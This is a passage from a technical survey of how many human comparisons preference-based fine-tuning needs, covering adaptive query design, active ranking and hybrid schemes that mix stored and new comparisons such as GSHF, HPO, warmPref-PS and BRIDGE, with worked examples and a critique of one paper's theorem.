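The two bounds agree on the rate, but their constants are far apart, at 30 in the upper bound and 0.0017 in the lower. With 100 features and a million labels, the upper bound is about 10, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 2. An adaptive method might therefore still cut real labelling costs tenfold.

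The developer must also be free to choose the prompts. Scheid and colleagues consider a stream in which prompts arrive one at a time and the learner picks a pair for each before seeing the next. On some streams, every algorithm's loss at the worst prompt stays above a positive constant however long the stream runs. This happens because a prompt unlike the others may appear only once, and its single label may be wrong.

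### What one round of feedback adds

Kim and colleagues combine a design with on-policy sampling. Labels depend only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so they construct the design in three steps:

1. For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that minimizes the largest uncertainty of any response's features relative to their average. The minimum is again d.
2. Subtract that average from the features, compute a second design over all prompt–response pairs, and record how often it uses each prompt.
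3. Draw prompts with the frequencies from step 2 and responses from the distributions in step 1.

This makes the worst variance factor at most d². Kim and colleagues leave open whether a better choice of prompts could reduce it to order d.

Their algorithm has two rounds, and in each round half of the comparisons come from the design and half from the current policy, which starts as π_ref. Suppose the first round leaves an average parameter error of ρ over the design. The reward error at any response is then at most about β · d · ρ. If ρ is at most 1/d, this error is at most about β everywhere, and the new policy covers the best policy, as in the two-batch scheme described earlier. In the second round, the comparisons from the new policy then measure rewards on the responses the best policy is likely to produce.

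With β of about 1/R, the algorithm needs on the order of dR²/ρ² comparisons, or d/(βε) in terms of suboptimality ε. The bound depends on neither the coverage coefficient C nor λ, the smallest feature variance under the best policy. For d = 10, R = 8 and ρ = 0.1, it gives 64,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. At R = 8, C can be as large as nine million, and the first batch of on-policy DPO grows in proportion to C.

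The choice of pairs removes C from the bound, and the feedback between rounds affects the dependence on d. With the design alone, the same argument would give d³R²/ρ², or 6.4 million comparisons. Both numbers are upper bounds, so they don't prove that one round of feedback reduces the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 100.

Rare responses remain a difficulty even when the number of labels doesn't depend on C, because the design needs a list of the possible responses and their features, including responses that π_ref almost never gives. For a language model, someone has to write or generate these responses, and the lower bound of Foster and colleagues on the number of generated responses applies to a learner that can find them only by sampling. Step 1 also requires a separate calculation for every prompt.

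### Exploring before or between labels

In a task with many steps, such as controlling a robot, a learner has to find out which trajectories its actions can produce before it can choose trajectories to compare. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) separates this exploration from the labelling. The learner explores without labels to estimate how the environment responds to its actions. It then repeatedly selects the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that the pairs selected so far cover poorly. It runs each selected pair of policies once and sends all the trajectories to labellers in a single batch. Finally, it fits a reward to the labels and plans with it.

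The single batch takes on the order of κ²d²/ε² labels, leaving out the number of steps and the size of the features. An earlier online algorithm labelled every pair of trajectories, which took on the order of (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² labels with S states and A actions. For S = 1,000, A = 10, d = 20 and reward gaps of at most 1, κ is 5.1, and the bounds are about 10,000/ε² labels for the single batch and 200 million/ε² for the online algorithm. Both figures are upper bounds. They differ because the learner needs many trajectories to learn how the environment works, but doesn't need labels for that.

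A learner that chooses pairs without seeing labels may pair an excellent trajectory with a terrible one, and the label is then almost certain in advance. This drawback appears in κ, which is about 150 if reward gaps can reach 5, making κ² about 22,600. A learner that reads the labels could pair trajectories of similar quality and learn more from each answer. The lower bound of Scheid and colleagues doesn't exclude this advantage, because it keeps rewards within 2 of each other. Zhan and colleagues reduce κ in another way. Their labellers compare two single actions and judge each by how well things could go afterwards, so κ depends on how much reward one wrong action can lose instead of on the total reward.

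*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. It adapts its queries to earlier answers but draws them from a fixed pool of unlabelled trajectories, all recorded before learning begins. Before each query, the learner trains several reward models on the answers so far and computes a value function from each. It then asks about the two trajectories whose difference in value these functions disagree on most.

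For N recordings and K queries, the loss is at most of order

√(C · L² / N) + √(κ · d_E · L / K),

up to logarithms. L is the effective number of steps over which rewards count, and d_E is the eluder dimension of the candidate reward differences. Coverage appears only in the first term, which shrinks as the developer adds cheap unlabelled recordings. The theorem covers a variant that selects pairs of policies and samples new trajectories from them, so it does not strictly apply to the algorithm that Yang and colleagues tested.

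The OPRIDE experiments used only ten queries per task. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, OPRIDE had an average normalized score of 65.3, against 57.0 for the best competing method. A comparison on seven tasks changed only the rule for choosing queries, and the average scores were 83.5 for OPRIDE's rule, 58.1 for random queries and 56.8 for queries on which the reward models disagreed most. Reward models can disagree about behaviour that no good policy would show, and resolving such disagreements doesn't improve the policy. No baseline used a list of queries designed in advance, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain required choosing queries based on earlier answers.

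### When one answer makes others unnecessary

For noisy labels and worst-case linear rewards, coverage is what matters, and one or two batches are enough. Adaptivity can save exponentially many comparisons when answers are reliable and the problem's structure lets one answer imply many others.

Suppose a person has a favourite answer length between 1 and 1,024 words and always prefers the answer closer to it. Comparing 512 words with 513 rules out half of the lengths, and if each later comparison halves the lengths that remain, ten comparisons find the favourite. A list of comparisons fixed in advance has to test all 1,023 boundaries between neighbouring lengths, because leaving one out would make the lengths on either side of it indistinguishable.

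*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) extends this to d dimensions. The learner knows the positions of n objects, and a person ranks them by distance from an unknown favourite point. Comparing two objects shows which side of the plane halfway between them the point lies on. The planes for all pairs cut the space into roughly n^(2d)/(2^d · d!) cells, one for each possible ranking. For n = 1,000 and d = 5 there are about 2.6 × 10²⁶ cells. Each answer provides at most one bit, so finding the right cell takes at least 88 comparisons.

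Their algorithm adds the objects one at a time in random order. It asks about a pair only if the pair's plane crosses the cell that contains the favourite point according to the answers so far, because otherwise those answers already imply the result. Once k objects are in place, a comparison between one of them and a new object is ambiguous with probability of order d/k². Each new object therefore needs about d/k questions on average, and the total is of order d · log n. In simulations with 100 objects, the algorithm never needed more than twice as many questions as the lower bound.

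Random comparisons do far worse, because they must include every plane that borders the right cell, and there are at least d of those. With m random pairs out of 499,500, the chance of including them all is at most about (m/499,500)⁵.

| Way of finding the exact ranking (n = 1,000, d = 5) | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | 88 |
| Adaptive, at twice the lower bound | 176 |
| Ordinary sorting, which ignores the positions | under 10,000 |
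| Random pairs, for an even chance | about 435,000 |
| Fixed list, for certainty | 499,500 |

The last row shows that the advantage comes from adaptivity. Each pair's plane separates two rankings that differ only in the order of that pair, so even a well-designed list of comparisons fixed in advance must include every pair to guarantee the exact ranking.

The d · log n figure is an average over equally likely rankings, and Jamieson and Nowak show that some arrangements may require at least n − 1 comparisons. Even then, ordinary sorting, which is adaptive, ranks 1,000 responses with under 10,000 comparisons. The result also depends on the goal of an exact ranking, which a policy doesn't need, since confusing two nearly equal responses does almost no harm. If a small loss is acceptable, the single batch of Scheid and colleagues needs on the order of d²/ε² labels, whatever the number of responses.

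Another assumption is that every answer is correct. If each answer is wrong with a fixed probability p below one half, and repeated questions get independent answers, the learner can take majority votes. It then uses on the order of d · log²(n)/(1 − 2p)² comparisons, still far fewer than the number of pairs. If the errors come from one person who repeats the same mistakes, repetition doesn't help. Jamieson and Nowak tested a version for that case on human judgments of 100 sounds, using a two-dimensional map of the sounds. The method queried 14.5% of the pairs, and its ranking disagreed with 31% of the judgments. The map itself disagreed with 23%.

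### Noise near a tie

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error probability approaches 50% as the two responses get closer in reward. An adaptive search compares increasingly similar candidates as it closes in on the best response, so its later comparisons need more labels. With a reward gap of 0.01, the better response wins 50.25% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 108,000 labels to be right 95% of the time. The last few steps of the search therefore need more labels than all the others together, and the exponential saving disappears. In the lower bound of Scheid and colleagues, the hard problem can change with the budget T, so its reward gaps can shrink as T grows.

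Adaptivity still saves many comparisons when a few items are close to the top-k cutoff and most are far from it. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) scores each item by its chance of beating a random opponent. With random pairs, finding the top k of n items takes on the order of n · log n/gap² comparisons, where the gap is the difference in score between the kth and (k+1)th items. An adaptive learner can compare each item only as often as its distance from the cutoff requires.

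For example, suppose the best of 1,000 responses leads the runner-up by 0.05 and all the others by 0.3. Leaving out logarithms and constants, comparing random pairs takes 1,000/0.05², or 400,000, comparisons. An adaptive learner needs 2/0.05² + 998/0.3², or about 12,000, because it soon stops comparing the 998 weaker responses. If all the other responses trailed the best by 0.05, it would also need 400,000.

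The savings from adaptivity are also limited in general. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) Time* (2026), which studies a family of choice models that includes Bradley–Terry, shows that one batch can replace any adaptive algorithm that compares each pair at most m times. The batch compares every pair m times, and the learner then runs the algorithm and looks up each result it requests. This takes 499,500 · m comparisons for 1,000 responses. The number of pairs is far too large if the batch must cover all the possible answers of a language model.

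Labellers usually answer questions in batches, and Scheid and colleagues suggest choosing each batch after reading the labels from the last one. In the example with 1,024 lengths, a first batch of 31 comparisons can narrow the favourite to a block of 32 lengths, and a second batch of 31 can find it within that block. The two rounds use 62 comparisons, while a single round needs 1,023. Five rounds of three comparisons reduce the total to 15, and asking one question at a time reduces it only to ten.

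## Hybrid schemes that add online comparisons to a stored dataset

Developers who collect comparisons in batches usually already have some. The Llama 2 project combined 1.5 million open-source comparisons with about 1.4 million new ones that its labellers made during training. The on-policy and two-batch schemes described earlier sample their first batch from π_ref, but a stored dataset is already fixed and may cover the best policy well, partly or not at all. A hybrid scheme is useful only if it does better than learning from the stored data alone and better than learning from online comparisons alone.

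### New comparisons against the reference policy

Xiong and colleagues proved a guarantee for this setting in December 2023. Their algorithm, Gibbs sampling from human feedback (GSHF), chooses the pair of policies for each round of the hybrid protocol. The main policy is the best one for the current reward estimate r̂. The second policy only supplies comparison responses that make the labels informative. If the stored data are good enough, the second policy is π_ref. Otherwise it is the policy whose features differ most from the main policy's in uncertain directions, within a limit on its KL divergence from the main policy.

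The version that uses π_ref shows how the two sources of data divide the work. The loss of the main policy π_t, compared with the best policy, is at most the sum of two errors:

(how much r̂ underrates π* relative to π_ref) + (how much r̂ overrates π_t relative to π_ref).

The stored data must keep the first error small. The new comparisons control the second, because each of them compares a response from π_t with one from π_ref. If r̂ badly overestimates π_t, the labels will reveal it. With d features the learner can make only about d such mistakes, up to logarithms, so at least one of the first d · ln d or so policies must have a small second error. The learner still has to find out which one, and Xiong and colleagues suggest using a validation set. Offline learning needs pessimism because the learner may overrate its own policy. Here the new comparisons correct that mistake, so the learner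 needs neither pessimism nor an exploration bonus.

Xiong and colleagues state the condition on the stored data in terms of uncertainty. Let Λ be √n times the uncertainty that the n stored comparisons leave about the average feature difference between π* and π_ref. This is single-policy coverage, and Λ² plays the part of the coverage coefficient. When the number of new comparisons is about the same as n, the learner reaches suboptimality ε once that number is of order

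κ² · (d² + d · Λ²) / ε²,

up to logarithms, where κ is again one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve.

This bound is the sum of two others in the same paper. Offline learning with pessimism needs about κ²dΛ²/ε² comparisons, and online learning with the exploring second policy needs about κ²d²/ε² with no stored data. The hybrid guarantee is therefore never better than either of the other two. In the jumper example with separate features, Λ² is about 0.8 and d is 3, so the three bounds are proportional to 2.4 (offline), 9 (online) and 11.4 (hybrid). The theorem does offer a simpler algorithm, which is useful because a language model has no formula for its own uncertainty.

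Xiong and colleagues explain that the bound is conservative because the proof doesn't use what the new comparisons reveal about the best policy. They argue "qualitatively" that the new data should also help reduce the first error. As π_t approaches π*, comparisons between π_t and π_ref become more like comparisons between π* and π_ref, which are the ones that reduce this error.

A short calculation supports them. Suppose all n comparisons were between π* and π_ref. In any direction, the average squared feature difference is at least the square of the average difference, so Λ would be at most 1 for any features, no matter how rarely π_ref gives the good responses. A stored dataset with Λ² = 1,000 would then contribute little compared with an equal number of new comparisons. The argument still lacks a proof of how soon π_t gets close enough to π* for this to apply. Kim and colleagues later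 proved such a result, but for a learner whose data all come from its own policies, starting with π_ref.

### An experiment with equal numbers of labels

Xiong and colleagues tested the π_ref version with the same number of labels for each method, which many such experiments don't do. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama-type model, took prompts from a public dataset of helpfulness questions, and set β = 0.1. A 13-billion-parameter reward model simulated the labellers and also scored the results. Offline DPO trained on 77,000 stored comparisons. The hybrid method used 25,000 of those and collected 52,000 new ones over three iterations.

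A third method, multi-step rejection sampling, generated new responses but used no new labels from the 13-billion-parameter model. It fitted a reward model to the stored comparisons, used that model to label responses from a sequence of policies that moved gradually away from π_ref, and ran DPO on the result. The last two columns of the table each give a method's wins plus half its ties against offline DPO on 100 prompts, judged by GPT-4.

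| Method | Stored labels | New labels | Reward, same kind of prompts | Reward, other prompts | GPT-4, same kind | GPT-4, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 77,000 | 0 | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50% | 50% |
| Multi-step rejection sampling | 77,000 | 0 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 57% | 60% |
| Hybrid GSHF with DPO | 25,000 | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 | 65% | 59% |

The hybrid learner clearly beat offline DPO with the same number of labels. But multi-step rejection sampling achieved about 85% of the same gain in reward without any new labels, and on the other prompts GPT-4 rated the two methods about equally. Most of the advantage over DPO therefore came from training on the model's own responses rather than from new labels. Response length may also have contributed. The hybrid learner's average response length grew from 161 to 263 over the three iterations, compared with 241 for DPO, and Xiong and colleagues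 note that many preference models favour longer answers.

When the stored data are poor, the second policy has to explore, and a developer needs a substitute for the uncertainty formula. Xiong and colleagues list some substitutes already in use. The developers of Claude compared models saved at different points in training, and the Llama 2 team also varied the sampling temperature. Another option is to draw several responses from the main policy and keep the one that a reward model ranks highest. With eight responses, the resulting policy has a KL divergence of at most 1.2 from the main policy, so it explores while staying close to it.

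### Putting stored comparisons into every update

A year later, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, set out to prove that stored data reduce the number of new comparisons, without assuming that those data cover anything. Their algorithm, HPO, builds on XPO, the optimistic version of DPO. (It is unrelated to HyPO, which adds unlabelled responses to stored comparisons and collects no new labels.) The developer chooses a number γ, which sets how many stored comparisons enter each update. Round t goes as follows:

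1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy π_t and one from a second policy. A fixed rule computes the second policy from the earlier ones, for example by mixing them all equally.
2. Ask a labeller to compare the two responses, and add the result to the t − 1 new comparisons from earlier rounds.
3. Draw γ comparisons at random, with replacement, from the stored dataset. These replace the stored comparisons of the previous round.
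4. Draw t + γ further responses from the second policy. Nobody labels these.
5. Choose as π_{t+1} the policy that minimizes α · Σ ln π(ỹ) + (DPO loss on the t new and γ stored comparisons), where the sum runs over the unlabelled responses from step 4.
6. Update the second policy.

After T rounds the algorithm returns the policy with the highest true value among π₁, …, π_T. Developers cannot observe true values, so in practice they would have to estimate them on a validation set.

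The sum in step 5 is XPO's optimism term with its weight α, and the DPO loss also includes the stored labels. If γ = 0, HPO does not use the stored data and is exactly XPO.

The share of stored comparisons in the loss is γ/(t + γ), so it falls as learning goes on. With γ = 500, it is almost 100% in the first round, 50% in round 500 and 33% in round 1,000. Over 1,000 rounds with γ = 500, the algorithm as written generates about a million unlabelled responses and collects 1,000 new labels.

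### What stored comparisons do to the exploration coefficient

HPO's guarantee uses a hybrid version of XPO's sequential extrapolation coefficient, which includes the stored comparisons among the earlier ones. With δ_t again the error in the reward difference that policy π_t implies for a pair, the hybrid coefficient is the largest possible value, over all sequences of T candidate policies, of

Σ_t (average of δ_t on new pairs)² / max( V², (t − 1) · average of δ_t² on earlier pairs + γ · average of δ_t² on stored pairs ),

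with V as in XPO's guarantee.

The only change from XPO's coefficient is the last term in the denominator. This term is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and adding it can't increase any of the fractions. The hybrid coefficient is therefore never larger than XPO's. The two can be equal, although Bose and colleagues state that the hybrid coefficient is always strictly smaller. If every stored comparison is between two identical responses, no policy makes an error on the stored pairs and the extra term is zero. Their printed definition also multiplies the stored term by t − 1, which would give the stored data too much weight, but the proof uses the form above.

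With N candidate policies that include the best one, and rewards between 0 and R, Theorem 1 states that with probability 1 − δ the suboptimality is at most of order

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √( (1 + γ/T) · SEC · ln(NT/δ) · ln T / T ),

where SEC is the hybrid coefficient. Stored comparisons do nothing about the factor e^(2R). They enter the bound in two places that pull in opposite directions. A larger γ shrinks SEC but increases 1 + γ/T.

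### Choosing γ

The two-response example shows both effects. Let β = 0.1, and suppose that a and b are equally good, so π_ref is the best policy. The other candidate gives b 99.995% of the time, which implies that b is better by 2. Whenever the learner follows this candidate, it compares b with a response from π_ref, which is almost certainly a, and the candidate's squared error is 4. V is 1 in this example.

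Without stored data, the first such round adds 4 to the coefficient and the following rounds add 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, for a total of 11.5 over 1,000 rounds. If one in ten stored comparisons is between b and a, the average squared error on the stored pairs is 0.4. With γ = 100, the first round then adds only 4/(100 × 0.4) = 0.1, because the learner already has evidence about b.

| γ | Hybrid coefficient | 1 + γ/T | Product |
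|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (XPO) | 11.5 | 1 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 1.01 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 11 | 7.6 |

The bound on the loss grows with the square root of the last column. If γ is too small, the learner wastes new comparisons on what it could have learned from the stored data. If γ is too large, the stored comparisons dominate the loss, so a mistake about newly tried responses barely changes the loss and the optimism term can outweigh the new evidence. Bose and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the stored data that may hinder exploration, and they recommend choosing γ in line with the number of rounds. In the example, the best γ is a little under half of T.

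Even then, the bound on the loss is only 37% lower than without stored data, and a larger dataset would not improve it. This is a weakness of the theorem, because a stored dataset of 10,000 comparisons would contain about 1,000 between b and a, enough to determine which is better without new labels. The bound is also far from useful at this scale. With R = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 500, it is about 8.6 after 1,000 rounds, leaving out an unspecified constant, while the worse candidate loses only 1.0.

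The theorem needs a limit on γ but does not state one. The proof treats the γ resampled comparisons as if each had a fresh label, but a comparison drawn ten times has the same label each time. If the dataset held a single comparison, in which the worse response happened to win, then with γ = 1,000 the loss would count that mistake 1,000 times. The guarantee is therefore credible only when γ is no larger than the number of stored comparisons.

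### A simulation of HPO

Bose and colleagues tested HPO on a linear problem with 500 possible responses and 100 features. Each prompt was a random point in the plane, and a fixed neural network turned each prompt and response into features. The stored dataset had 500 comparisons between responses from π_ref, or five per feature, and γ was 500. The baselines were offline DPO, online DPO, and both the offline and online versions of VPO, which applies optimism or pessimism to a reward model.

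The offline methods did poorly with 500 comparisons, as intended. HPO used the same 500 and then added new ones, and its regret grew much more slowly than that of the online methods. To make the comparison fair, Bose and colleagues counted stored and new comparisons equally, so at a total of 1,000, HPO had used 500 of each and the online methods had used 1,000 new ones. HPO had the lowest suboptimality at equal totals.

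That is a stronger result than the theory predicts, since Theorem 1 concerns the number of new comparisons and not the total. It is also slightly suspicious, because the stored pairs came from π_ref, and an online learner could have drawn its own first 500 pairs from π_ref and had equivalent data for the same number of comparisons. More likely, the online baselines chose their early comparisons badly, or their optimizer, which took only 20 steps per iteration, made poor use of them. Li and Yan's example, in which VPO keeps comparing two bad responses, shows how an online method can do worse than random pairs from π_ref.

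### Stored comparisons and new scores

GSHF and HPO assume that the stored and new labels come from the same source and are equally reliable, so one loss can cover both. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its setting, the stored data are comparisons, but each new observation is a numeric score for a single response, equal to its true reward plus random noise. The setting is meant for cases where a reward model gives scores during training because people are too slow and expensive, and for cases where a model trained on the preferences of many people has to adapt to one user.

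Their model of the rater has two parameters. Rewards are linear with weights θ, but the rater judges by slightly different weights ϑ, and prefers y to y′ with probability

σ( k · ⟨ϑ, φ(y) − φ(y′)⟩ ).

The parameter k is the rater's deliberateness. A rater with k = 0 answers at random, and one with a very large k always picks the response that looks better to them. The parameter λ is the rater's knowledgeability. Each component of ϑ differs from the same component of θ by a random amount with standard deviation 1/λ, so with d features the typical distance between ϑ and θ is √d/λ.

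More comparisons fix only one of the two kinds of incompetence. They average out a careless rater's errors, but if the rater has the wrong idea of what is good, they only give a more precise estimate of that wrong idea. With four features and λ = 1, the learner would end up a distance of about 2 from θ however many comparisons it stored, and only the new scores could correct this. When adapting to one user, λ describes how close that user's taste is to the general public's.

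The algorithm, warmPref-PS, uses posterior sampling. The learner starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it on the stored comparisons. In each round it samples one θ from the distribution, picks the response that would be best if that θ were correct, observes the score and updates the distribution again. A response whose score is uncertain sometimes looks best under the sampled θ, so the learner tries it without an explicit exploration bonus.

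The exact update is too hard to compute, so the practical version fits θ and ϑ together by minimizing the sum of

- the squared errors on the scores, which depend on θ
- the Bradley–Terry loss on the stored comparisons, which depends on ϑ
- (λ²/2) · ‖θ − ϑ‖², plus a term for the prior.

The last line determines how much the stored comparisons influence the result. A large λ forces the learner's weights to agree with the rater's, while a small λ lets them differ. Adding random noise to each part before minimizing makes the solution behave roughly like a random draw from the distribution.

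### How much a few stored comparisons are worth

Agnihotri and colleagues first ask how many stored comparisons are enough to identify the best response. For two responses with reward gap Δ, a rater who knows the true rewards and a learner with no prior opinion, their formula for being 95% sure is

n > 2.94/(kΔ).

With kΔ = 0.1, the formula gives 30, which is the lead that one response needs over the other. This equals the number of comparisons only if the same response wins them all, as the proof assumes. At this gap the better response wins only 52.5% of the time, so building a lead of 30 takes about 590 comparisons on average.

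The paper also bounds the regret over T rounds with A possible responses. The main term is of order √(T · S · ln S), where S limits how many responses could still be the best given the stored comparisons. A second term covers the chance that the best response is not among them. When the dataset is large and the rater is both careful and well informed, the regret stops growing like √T. But S is the smaller of A and roughly (A · ln(kT)/k)². In the paper's standard experiment, with A = 10, T = 100 and k = 10, the second quantity is 48, so S is 10 and the main term is no smaller than it would be without stored data. The stored data start to lower the main term at a k of about 25, where a response that is better by 0.2 wins 99% of the time.

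The simulation results look more favorable than the theorem. The simulations used 10 responses with four features, 100 rounds and, unless stated otherwise, 20 stored comparisons, k = 10 and λ = 100. Stored comparisons lowered the regret, and the reduction was larger with a more competent rater or a larger dataset. With only five stored comparisons and what Agnihotri and colleagues call a mediocre rater (k = 5), the regret was 25–50% lower. That rater is still fairly good, since a response that is better by 0.5 wins 92% of the time.

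The algorithm needs k and λ as inputs, and a developer wouldn't normally know them. Agnihotri and colleagues gave it wrong values, and separately let it estimate k from the stored data. It performed worse in both cases but still beat the baselines, which included posterior sampling without the stored data. All the tests used synthetic data and averaged results over five runs.

Scores from a reward model trained only on the stored comparisons add no information about preferences, so the first intended use has a problem that the simulations can't show. The setting makes most sense when the scores come from a new source, such as the individual user.

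### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

The stored data can also be examples of good behaviour, with no labels at all. Language-model training usually follows this order, since a model first imitates written answers and then learns from comparisons. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse it for tasks with a finite number of states and actions and a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, works in three stages:

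1. Fit a policy to n demonstrations by imitation, and estimate from the same data how actions change the state.
2. Build a set of policies that contains the best one with high probability. The set is a ball around the imitated policy, and its radius shrinks like 1/√n. Distance here means Hellinger distance, which measures how much two policies' distributions over complete sequences differ.
3. In each of T rounds, choose the two policies in the ball, among those that could still be best given the labels, whose comparison is most uncertain. Ask for one comparison between them and update the reward estimate.

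The regret, up to logarithms and factors for the size of the task, is at most of order

√T · √(ln(1 + T/n)) + √T / √(n · γ_min).

The number γ_min (no relation to HPO's γ) is the smallest nonzero probability with which the demonstrator visits any state. With no constants and T = 10,000, the formula gives:

| Demonstrations n | γ_min = 0.01 | γ_min = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 315 | 1,215 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 183 |
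| 1 million | 11 | 20 |

For a fixed T, the regret goes to zero as n grows. When n is much larger than T, the first term is about T/√n, so keeping it constant as T grows requires on the order of T² demonstrations.

This gain depends on the strong assumption that the demonstrations come from the best policy. If they do, enough of them would teach the learner that policy by imitation alone, and the comparisons would add nothing. If they don't, the ball can exclude the best policy. Suppose the demonstrator in the jumper example always answers y₂ (blot and rinse), while people prefer y₃, and there is no KL penalty. As the demonstrations accumulate, the ball shrinks around y₂ until it excludes y₃. The learner then never collects a comparison between the two, and it loses 1 in every round. GSHF and HPO avoid this problem because neither rules out a response merely for being absent from the stored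 data.

The constants in the radius are also large. For a small task with five states, two actions, five steps and γ_min = 0.1, the 95% radius after 10,000 demonstrations is 2.7. No two distributions are that far apart in Hellinger distance, so the ball contains every policy and the demonstrations have not narrowed the search. After 100,000 demonstrations the radius is 0.73, and the ball starts to exclude some policies. In Macuglia and colleagues' experiments on small discrete tasks and simulated robots, BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitation or online preference learning alone, so the radius is probably much too cautious.

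A small γ_min is a more basic obstacle for language models. Because a language model's state includes all the text so far, γ_min is the probability of the rarest text the demonstrator might write. If the demonstrator chooses between two equally likely continuations at each of 20 steps, γ_min is about one in a million, and the second term of the bound falls below √T only after a million demonstrations.

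## How many online comparisons close the gap

The guarantees for GSHF and HPO don't give the number of new comparisons a particular dataset still needs. In the simplest case that number is a sum, and most of the published bounds can be checked against it.

### Adding up what the stored data lack

Suppose prompts come in 100 equally common kinds. Each kind has two possible responses whose rewards differ by 1, and the learner doesn't know which is better. Labels for one kind give no information about the others, and there is no KL penalty. Labellers pick the better response 73% of the time, so a majority vote over 23 comparisons is wrong less than 1% of the time. A learner that starts with no data therefore needs 23 × 100 = 2,300 comparisons to bring its average loss below 0.01.

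With nᵢ stored comparisons of kind i, the number of new ones is

Σᵢ max(0, 23 − nᵢ).

The size of the dataset matters much less than how it is spread. Each of these datasets has 2,300 comparisons:

| Stored comparisons | New comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 23 of each kind | 0 |
| all in 80 of the kinds, about 29 each | 460 |
| all of one kind | 2,277 |

In the second row, the developer would still need 460 comparisons of the missing kinds even after collecting a million more of the same 80 kinds. Without those 460, every learner has some case in which it chooses the wrong response for the missing kinds half of the time, so its average loss there is at least 0.1. The developer doesn't have to collect them live, since the stored prompts already show which kinds are missing. But a learner that reads the labels as they arrive, and stops comparing a pair once one response leads by five wins,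 needs about 11 comparisons per kind on average instead of 23 and is still wrong less than 1% of the time.

In this example each prompt depends on a single unknown. With a linear reward, one response can depend on all d features, so the errors add up. If the estimate has a standard error of s in each of d independent directions, the estimated reward of a response whose features line up with the errors is off by about s√d. Keeping that below ε takes s = ε/√d, or on the order of d/ε² comparisons per direction and d²/ε² in total. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants:

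| What the learner starts with | New comparisons | For d = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | d²/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| 80 directions with d/ε² stored comparisons each | 20 · d/ε² | 200,000 |
| 80 directions known almost exactly | 20²/ε² | 40,000 |

The last row is smaller because only 20 directions still contribute errors, so each can be estimated less precisely.

### HPO's count of poorly covered directions

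Bose and colleagues state a result of the same form. Their Theorem 4 says that for linear rewards between 0 and R, and with the number of stored comparisons in each update (γ) of the same order as T, HPO's suboptimality is at most of order

R · e^(2R) · √(d · d_hyb / T),

up to logarithms. Reaching ε therefore takes on the order of d · d_hyb/ε² new comparisons instead of d²/ε², if we leave out the reward scale.

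The number d_hyb is meant to count the directions that the stored data cover poorly. It is the number of eigenvalues that are at most of order 1/T in the matrix M of feature differences, defined earlier, computed from the stored comparisons with a small multiple of the identity added. This is a very lenient standard for coverage. If the dataset also holds T comparisons, an eigenvalue of 1/T corresponds to about one comparison in that direction, whereas the requirement in the table above is 10,000.

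With this definition, Theorem 4 can't be right, because it contradicts the paper's own lower bound for online learning. Suppose an online learner splits its first T comparisons evenly among all d directions, treats them as a stored dataset, and then runs HPO for T more rounds. Every eigenvalue is about 1/d, far above 1/T, so no direction counts as poorly covered. Even if we set d_hyb to 1, Theorem 4 gives a loss of order √(d/T). But the learner has made 2T online comparisons, and by Theorem 3, on some problem any such learner has a loss of at least order d/√T. The two theorems can't both hold for large d.

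The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which bounds the hybrid exploration coefficient by

2 · Σᵢ ln(1 + 4T/(γλᵢ)),

where λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue. The proof then sets γ to order T and keeps only the terms for poorly covered directions. With γ = T, each discarded term is ln(1 + 4/λᵢ). No eigenvalue can be much above 4, so each of these terms is at least about ln 2, and the sum is still of order d. A larger γ shrinks the terms, but Theorem 1 multiplies the coefficient by 1 + γ/T, which cancels the gain. The argument therefore proves a loss of order d/√T, which online learning can achieve without any stored data.

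The idea behind d_hyb is still useful, since the 100-kinds example shows a real saving in online comparisons. A correct version would count a direction as covered only if it has about as many stored comparisons as the target accuracy requires.

### The claim to beat both pure methods

Bose and colleagues conclude that HPO beats the lower bounds for purely offline and purely online learning whenever d_hyb is clearly smaller than d. By those bounds (their Theorems 2 and 3), for every algorithm there is a problem on which it loses at least on the order of d/√n after n ≥ d² stored comparisons, or d/√T after T online ones. If we repaired the definition of d_hyb so that d · d_hyb/ε² were a true upper bound, how much of their conclusion about HPO would hold?

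The comparison with online learning would be fair. d_hyb depends only on which pairs the dataset contains, so any hidden reward can come with a dataset that has a small d_hyb. An online learner that ignores the dataset would therefore still need d²/ε² comparisons on the hardest of these problems.

The comparison with offline learning is weaker because it sets n equal to T, although a hybrid learner has both n stored comparisons and T new ones. If d = 100, d_hyb = 20, n = 1,000,000 and T = 10,000, then, ignoring constants, the offline lower bound is about 0.1 and the hybrid upper bound is about 0.45.

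The offline bound also describes only one level of coverage. It comes from *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022), which studies numeric scores. The paper proves that offline learning needs on the order of d · Λ²/ε² samples, where Λ again measures how poorly the stored data cover the best policy's features. Bose and colleagues get d²/ε² by setting Λ to √d. The bound covers every learning rule, although they describe it as covering algorithms that use ℓ₂ confidence sets. The ℓ₂ refers to how Li and colleagues measure coverage.

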